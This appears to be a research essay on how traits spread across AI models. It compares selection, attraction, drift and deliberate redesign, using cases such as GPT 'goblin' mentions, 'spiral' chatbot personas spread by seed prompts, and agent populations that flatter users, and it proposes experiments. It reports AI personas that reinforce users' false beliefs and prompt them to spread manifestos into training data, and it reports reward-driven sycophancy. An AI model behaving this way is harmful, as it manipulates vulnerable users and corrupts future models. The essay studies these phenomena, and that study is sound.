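OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. This drop is weak evidence about training, because Nerdy had accounted for two thirds of all goblin mentions. If its users had begun to get ordinary answers, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds without any change to the model.

GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The habit therefore outlasted the prompt that first made it noticeable. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may have been training the habit in again while the recycled answers passed it on.

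An experiment with smaller models suggests what selection and attraction might each contribute. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, then trained a series of successors, each on the previous model's outputs. When every successor started from the same original model and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers, the trait usually faded or stayed level. With enough examples, it could last for 20 rounds without growing. It grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model, each time teaching it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's.

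If OpenAI's much larger models behave similarly, recycled answers could have sustained the goblin mentions, but a reward that favoured them more likely caused their growth. OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it did both, we can't tell from a drop in goblin mentions in later models how much each change contributed. OpenAI could separate the effects by training two otherwise identical models, one with only the reward removed and one with only the data filtered.

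OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of the creatures. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can measure how much of the habit the instruction hides.

Most plausibly, a reward during training selected answers that mentioned goblins, and later models inherited the habit, at least partly through answers reused as training data. This is selection among outputs, which doesn't imply selection among models. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that goblins led people to adopt any model. Users had complained about GPT-5.1's manner, few responses came from the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 was simply the next model in the series. To test whether goblins made people more likely to adopt a model, researchers would need to offer them versions that differed only in their use of goblins.

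### The spiral personas

A persona is a character that a chatbot adopts in conversation. In September 2025, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described a family of personas that talk about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found almost no cases before January 2025, a trickle after that, and a surge at the start of April.

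Typically, a user came to believe that a chatbot had woken up and began to post its manifestos or campaign for its rights. Few of these users were psychotic. Lopez nevertheless considers most of the personas parasitic, because they reinforced users' false beliefs and prompted them to create more personas like these.

Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in a new conversation. A "spore" is a stored description of a particular persona, which lets a user restore it later or move it to another company's chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. Many of the manifestos were meant to enter the training data of future models.

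### Spiral texts as replicators

On one reading, the spiral is a replicator, something that gets itself copied. The population consists of texts rather than models. People rewrite seeds and repost the ones that work, so more effective seeds leave more descendants. *Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on the biology of parasites to argue that the replicator is the underlying pattern of ideas and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly even if the pattern behind it spread at the user's expense.

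According to the essay, the harm should depend on how a pattern spreads. A persona that relies on a long private relationship needs its user to keep functioning and coming back, but a pattern that spreads through training data only needs someone to upload the text. The second kind can therefore do the user more harm without spreading less.

One objection in the comments is that AI models don't evolve by natural selection, because developers copy their weights without errors and training shapes their behaviour. This is a good argument against treating the models as the replicators, but seeds are texts, and people do copy them with changes. Another reader objected that an AI could deliberately write a more persuasive seed, without waiting for selection among random changes. In cultural evolution, this is called guided variation. The essay's author replied that deliberate improvement and selection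 probably work together, as they do in human culture, and expected selection to play a large part, but was very unsure.

A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* complained that it said too little about why people spread these texts. Someone who believes that a chatbot is a suffering mind has an obvious reason to post its appeals. Describing Christianity as a text that infects people would explain just as little if it left out what Christians believe. Another reader answered that the texts can spread the same way whether or not their claims are true. Both points are compatible with selection, since people may copy a more convincing text more often. But we can't predict which texts will spread without knowing what convinces people.

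### A character the models already had

The rival explanation is that models fall into this style on their own. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude talked freely to each other, they drifted towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language, which it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. No user had supplied a seed, and the report came only weeks after the surge on Reddit, so spiral posts probably had little time to enter Claude's training data. Lopez thinks the two phenomena are the same.

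Similar themes appeared even earlier. In March 2024, one of Lopez's readers had written about subjects that base models kept returning to, including recursion, the void and life inside a simulation. Another reader replied that the personas might still have ancestors, such as Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose conversations became training data for later models. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collects texts for tracing that kind of transfer. A model that produces the style without a seed may therefore still have inherited part of it from older chatbots.

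A third reader compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already take the same shape. A seed might likewise trigger a character that the model already had. *Persona Parasitology* suggests in a footnote that prions may be the better analogy. If so, selection could determine which seeds become popular, while the character they bring out would be an attractor.

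Researchers could test this by giving seeds from two personas to each of two models. The character would come from the text if the results grouped by seed, and mostly from the model if they grouped by model. Itzhak and colleagues used the same kind of swap to trace cognitive biases.

Lopez's own observations give some support to the second possibility. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, while other models could sustain a persona but rarely started one. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) argues from this that the model is more than a passive host, because its training determines which personas emerge easily.

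The same critic questions how independent the cases were. Lopez had noticed that many personas used the word "ache" for the lack of continuity between conversations, and that some users were upset to find that others had "stolen" their insights. But most of these users were talking to one model, and all the models had learned from much the same text. This is Galton's problem again, since a thousand users of GPT-4o don't provide a thousand independent observations of what AI models tend to say.

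### Experiments without users

Experiments in which models talk to each other avoid part of this problem, because no user can bring in a seed. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) paired each of seven models with a copy of itself for 60-message conversations. The models had no task and began with "Hello!". Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started using spiritual or symbolic language within the first half and kept using it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

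Models from four companies converged without users, although the researchers gave them an open-ended prompt that encouraged exploration. The tendency isn't universal, even among models from the same developer, since the two Claude models differed. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which stage each conversation had reached. A bigger weakness is that the study came late enough for developers to have trained the newest models on spiral posts and discussions of Anthropic's report. Some of the four that converged may have learned the style from that text.

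Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), which also found that conversations settle, but into different states for different models. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used simple prompts to keep GPT, Claude and Gemini models focused on their own processing. The models' descriptions of that state were more alike across companies than their descriptions in the control conditions. A short prompt can apparently bring out similar talk in different models, as the comparison with prions would suggest.

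The most direct comparison of selection with attraction is in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model write and revise messages that pass from one AI agent to another, and kept the ones that spread best. Many of the successful messages had a mystical tone. To check whether selection had produced it, the researchers asked the same model for messages that had not been through any selection.

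Resonance, echoes and similar images appeared in 29% of the fresh messages and 22% of the selected ones. Talk of a coming great unity appeared in 50% of the fresh messages and 14% of the selected ones. Selection therefore hadn't created these themes, which came largely from the model that wrote the messages. The themes seemed to help messages spread somewhat, since messages rewritten without them spread less well on average, but some messages spread well without them. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence of great success.

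A trait can grow stronger during a conversation without growing stronger from one model to the next. One trait Roe and colleagues studied was a spiral persona, which told a lonely user that "the Spiral sees all". When new models learned only by imitating an older model's outputs, this trait also usually persisted or faded. Posting manifestos might therefore help preserve the style in future models, but the experiment gives little reason to expect posting alone to strengthen it.

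### The prediction for late 2026

*Persona Parasitology* predicts that if selection is strong, distinct strains should appear within about a year. Some would suit Reddit and others Discord, some would maintain long relationships and others would spread fast, and some would attract people with no interest in mysticism. Behaviour that helps the personas spread, such as asking users to post seeds, should persist, while arbitrary symbols such as the spiral should change more. If the personas still had the same imagery, behaviour and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, and so against the paper's theory.

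The little research reported since then points towards uniformity. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026) notes that material from communities interested in AI sentience has been converging on the same imagery, with the spiral at its centre. But it cites Lopez's 2025 essay for the role of the spiral, so this may not be a new observation. Nobody appears to have published a count of spiral texts by style, date and channel, which is needed to test the prediction.

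Uniformity would also be weaker evidence against selection than it seems. The essay warns that if the phenomenon stays small, strains may not have had enough generations to separate. Suppose a new strain starts at 1% of seeds, leaves 10% more descendants than the others, and has a generation time of two weeks. After 60 weeks, it would make up only 15% of seeds. Selection can also produce uniformity itself, if one successful seed spreads through every forum.

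Variety among personas wouldn't distinguish selection from attraction either, because different models may pull personas towards different styles. It would be stronger evidence of selection if personas on the same model differed according to how they spread, with those in private relationships doing less harm than those that users advertise.

The decline of the spiral personas may be better evidence than their imagery. Lopez saw them decline noticeably from August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the model soon returned as an option and some new cases still appeared. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argues that new cases stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o had gone, and that training for engagement had taught the model to please certain users with vaguely spiritual talk. That would be attraction during training, and it would explain why new cases didn't keep up the original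 pace even though people could still paste the seeds into other chatbots. But a parasite can also decline when it loses its main host, so the timing doesn't rule out the replicator reading.

On balance, the evidence favours attraction as the source of the mystical style, since several models reach it without seeds and the agents' messages developed it without needing selection. Copying between users may still explain why the spiral became the style's symbol, much as Acerbi and Mesoudi use selection to explain why Dracula is better known than other undead characters.

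*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* proposes an experiment that could tell selection from attraction. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral texts written after April 2025 and one without them, and ask each neutral questions about the gaps between conversations. If only the first model used the personas' vocabulary, it would have learned that vocabulary from the texts. If both did, the vocabulary would have some other source, possibly including older chatbot conversations in the shared training data.

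## Combining the tests in one study

No single test of the six can distinguish all four explanations for a spreading trait: selection, attraction, drift and deliberate redesign, in which a developer tries to give the next model a trait or remove one. Redesign counts as transformation in the Price equation, but it can start, stop or change direction whenever a developer decides. In the table, matching letters within a row mark explanations that can predict the same result.

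| Test | Selection | Attraction | Drift | Deliberate redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of descendants | Models with the trait have more | No link (a) | No link, except by chance (a) | No link (a) |
| Starting share | Can't spread from zero (a) | Can spread from zero (b) | Can't spread from zero (a) | Can spread from zero (b) |
| Curve of spread | S-shaped (a) | Fastest at the start, but sometimes S-shaped (a) | Irregular, but sometimes S-shaped (a) | A jump when the new version appears |
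| Lines of descent | Children take after their parents (a) | Children gain the trait when their parents lack it (b) | Children take after their parents (a) | Children gain the trait when their parents lack it (b) |
| Separate families | Alike if they compete for the same users (a) | Alike if they share data or raters (a) | Alike only by chance | Alike if their developers share a goal (a) |
| Reversed incentive | The trait gradually becomes rarer, but existing models keep it | No change until the training changes (a) | No consistent change (a) | Later versions lose the trait, perhaps at once |

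Attraction and redesign are the hardest pair to separate because they match in four of the six rows. They differ only in the curve of spread and the response to a reversed incentive, and both depend on timing. An observer therefore needs to know when developers made their decisions as well as what their models did.

### When several tests agree

Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't all go wrong for the same reason. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters.

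Suppose selection and attraction are the only possible explanations and are initially equally likely. A sound test favours selection 60% of the time if selection is at work and 30% of the time if attraction is. Each test also has a 20% chance of a fault that makes it favour selection whichever explanation is true. The probability that a test favours selection is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 under selection and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 under attraction. By Bayes' rule, one such result raises the probability of selection from 50% to 0.68/(0.68 + 0.44), or 61%.

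If faults occur independently in each test, every further result in favour of selection multiplies the odds of selection over attraction by 0.68/0.44. If one fault would affect all the tests, the probability that n tests all favour selection is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6ⁿ under selection and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ under attraction.

| Tests, all favouring selection | Probability of selection if faults are independent | Probability of selection if one fault affects all tests |
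|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 70% | 64% |
| 3 | 79% | 63% |
| 5 | 90% | 56% |

If five tests may share a fault, a unanimous result in favour of selection is weaker evidence than a single test favouring it. Even if selection were at work, five sound tests would all favour it only 8% of the time, so unanimity is more likely to come from the fault.

A family tree reconstructed from models' answers could cause such a fault by making flattery look inherited and making models that flatter seem to have more children. Using one AI grader for every measurement carries a similar risk, which researchers can reduce by using graders from different companies.

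### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment can separate selection from attraction more clearly. Researchers could set up populations of AI agents that all run on the same language model but follow different written instructions, some of which tell the agent to praise the user. In each generation, new agents replace the old ones. In half of the populations, agents that earn more from simulated customers have more descendants. In the other half, the researchers choose parents at random. Within each half, new agents in some populations copy their parent's instructions word for word, while new agents in the others rewrite them.

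Each population should start with a known share of agents that praise users, and some should start with none. Halfway through, the researchers reverse the payoff so that customers prefer agents that don't praise them.

The next table shows the average results for invented strengths of each force. Wherever success counts, agents with the habit have 10% more descendants than the others until the reversal after generation 10, when agents without it begin to have 10% more. Rewriting gives the habit to one in ten of the copies that would otherwise lack it, and never removes it.

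| Reproduction | Copying | Start at 0%: generation 10 | Start at 0%: generation 20 | Start at 20%: generation 10 | Start at 20%: generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Exact | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| By success | Exact | 0% | 0% | 39% | 20% |
| Random | Rewritten | 65% | 88% | 72% | 90% |
| By success | Rewritten | 76% | 83% | 84% | 87% |

Selection alone raises the habit from 20% to 39%, then brings it back down after customers turn against it. Attraction alone produces the habit where there was none, and the customers' reversal has no effect on it. Drift scatters the separate runs but doesn't move their average. When selection and attraction both operate, the habit keeps spreading after the reversal, because rewriting adds it faster than selection removes it. Someone who watched only those populations might wrongly conclude that success had no effect on reproduction.

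To test whether the forces interact, researchers can estimate each one from the populations where it acts alone, then calculate how common the habit should become in the combined populations if neither force altered the other. From a 20% start, selection alone adds 19 percentage points in ten generations and attraction alone adds 52. Without any interaction, the two together add 64 points, bringing the share to 84%. Simply adding the separate effects would give 71 points, which is too high because an agent that already has the habit can't gain it again. An observed share well above 84% would suggest that rewriting gives selection better variants to work with, and a share well below it would suggest that rewriting undoes whatever made the successful agents succeed.

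The populations need to be fairly large. If a trait starts at 20% and researchers draw 20 parents at random in each generation, with repeats allowed, chance alone gives its share a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points after ten generations. With 200 parents, the standard deviation is about 9 points.

The agents that rewrite instructions must not know what earns money, or they may redesign the instructions deliberately. Researchers could study deliberate redesign by adding populations whose agents do know. These agents could start removing the praise immediately after the reversal.

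### The nearest experiments

Among studies of people, Eriksson and Coultas's work on disgusting stories comes closest to combining the tests. According to Stubbersfield (2022), they divided transmission into three phases: choosing what to receive, storing and retrieving it from memory, and choosing what to pass on. People select among stories in the first and third phases, and memory can change the stories in the second. The retelling chains match random reproduction with rewriting, because no one chose which stories were passed on. The choice tasks match reproduction by success with exact copying.

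*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) combines the two processes in a simulation based on an experiment with people. Learners choose a teacher by reward, then keep the better of the taught strategy and their own. The simulation compares populations with no machines, machines only in the first generation, and machines in every generation. This is similar to varying a trait's starting share.

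In an early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve language-model agents play a giving game for ten generations. Recipients got twice what donors gave up. The richer half of each group survived each generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Average wealth, which rises with generosity, grew in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not in groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents.

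Selection and attraction may both have made the agents more generous. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, which is selection. But new agents were also often more generous than the survivors, which suggests a bias in the rewriting. Vallinder and Hughes say that ruling out such a bias would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so some of the rewriting may have been deliberate redesign.

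The starting level may have mattered too. Cooperation grew in the three Claude runs whose first generation gave away at least 50% on average, and failed in the two that began at 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but researchers could test for one by setting the starting level themselves.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) used exact copying instead. Models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Successful players passed on their attitude unchanged until only one attitude was left.

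*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models, using twelve players and 500 runs per condition. If reproduction were random, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so the study needed no separate experiment to estimate drift. With one set of Gemini 2.5 Flash strategies, aggression took over in 65% of the runs that began with eight of the twelve players aggressive. Drift alone would give 67%, so this high rate is not evidence of selection for aggression. When the three attitudes started with equal shares, aggression took over in only 24% of runs, compared with 33% under drift, so selection worked against it.

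Cooperative players won more often than either rival in most of the conditions that started equal and had no random errors. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in larger groups. It simulated 512 users who copied the AI model and attitude of higher-scoring peers, and selfish assistants came to dominate. Its games involved many anonymous players, who can't easily retaliate against a single cheat the way players in a pair can. Whether selection favours a trait therefore depends on the game, and a result from one game may not carry over to the chatbot market.

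Most of these experiments select among strategies or instructions. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) instead selects among very small models, each of which produces a text that trains its successor. In a line selected for skill at a block-catching task, performance rose from about chance to perfect in 107 steps. Another line carried 100 facts that didn't affect reproduction, and 26 of them had changed after 300 steps. Including such facts lets researchers measure drift within the same experiment, though each result here comes from a single line.

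The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues comes closest to the full design, because it compares reproduction by success with random replacement under the same rewriting instruction. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when success determined reproduction and wrong answers cost money, compared with a rise to 67% under random replacement. Rewriting might explain up to half of the rise, although the random populations went through more than twice as many rewrites per round. The researchers could attribute the gain in accuracy over the random populations to selection, but they could not do the same for the extra text that agents wrote.

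Lines of descent provided a second check. Where agents paid for each token, an average of 1.3 of the 20 founding lines survived, compared with 6.7 under random replacement at almost the same rate. Success had clearly affected which agents reproduced, regardless of how the rewriting changed the prompts.

The wording of the rewriting instruction can also change the result. When Gurkan and colleagues asked a model for "a small mutation", chains of 300 steps visited an average of 1.7 program structures, compared with 140 when they asked for "exploratory modifications". A two-by-two experiment should therefore use several instructions, because with only one it may measure the effect of that instruction's wording.

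| | Copied exactly | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Random reproduction, or none | Drift baseline in Zúñiga Bolívar | Gurkan and colleagues; *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*; random replacement in Pilgrim and colleagues |
| Reproduction by success | *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*; Zúñiga Bolívar; Willis and colleagues; Hintze, with copying errors | Vallinder and Hughes; market conditions in Pilgrim and colleagues |

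None of these studies compares all four cells or reverses the payoff midway. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* comes closer, with a theoretical model. It compares fixed inheritance with inherited learning after a different behaviour begins to succeed, and allows the best behaviour to start at zero. It also covers learning from a faulty evaluator, which pulls behaviour away from what succeeds. But it assumes the direction of learning, which an experiment would measure. Gurkan and colleagues call the interaction between selection and a model's own tendencies an open question.

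### Records for studying real models

Outside the laboratory, researchers need records of how models reproduce. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* lists the main events: developers copy a model, keep it in service, fine-tune it, distil it or use it as a base for further training. The records should include dates because the paper's account of selection assumes that what makes a model successful stays roughly constant over the period studied.

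| Record | What outsiders can get | What usually only developers hold |
|---|---|---|
| Parentage | Parent tags for open models, with gaps | Parents of closed models, and versions never released |
| Training-data sources | Detailed records for a few open models, such as Olmo 3 | Most other sources, including whose outputs a model learned from |
| Trait measurements | Scores for any model still available for testing | Scores for unreleased versions and for closed models that outsiders didn't test in time |
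| Usage | Downloads, votes in public arenas and occasional company figures | Users and conversations per model, and which model answered each one |
| Retirement dates | Announced withdrawals | Unannounced changes, and the reasons for a withdrawal |

Trait measurements are the most urgent, because outsiders can't test a closed model once the company withdraws it. Researchers should give every model the same prompts at regular intervals, keep the full answers for later graders, and include some unchanging models for comparison. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Anthropic promises to keep the same underlying model behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 as long as it is available.

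Outsiders depend on developers for information about parentage and usage. A company could provide this without publishing weights or training data. It could give each version, including rejected ones, a code and list its parents, the models whose outputs it was trained on, its monthly share of use and its dates of service.

Researchers can practise on simulated populations in the meantime. Pilgrim and colleagues have published the code, prompts and transcripts from their 30 runs. Anyone could use these to trace each agent's parent and measure how much selection and rewriting each changed accuracy.
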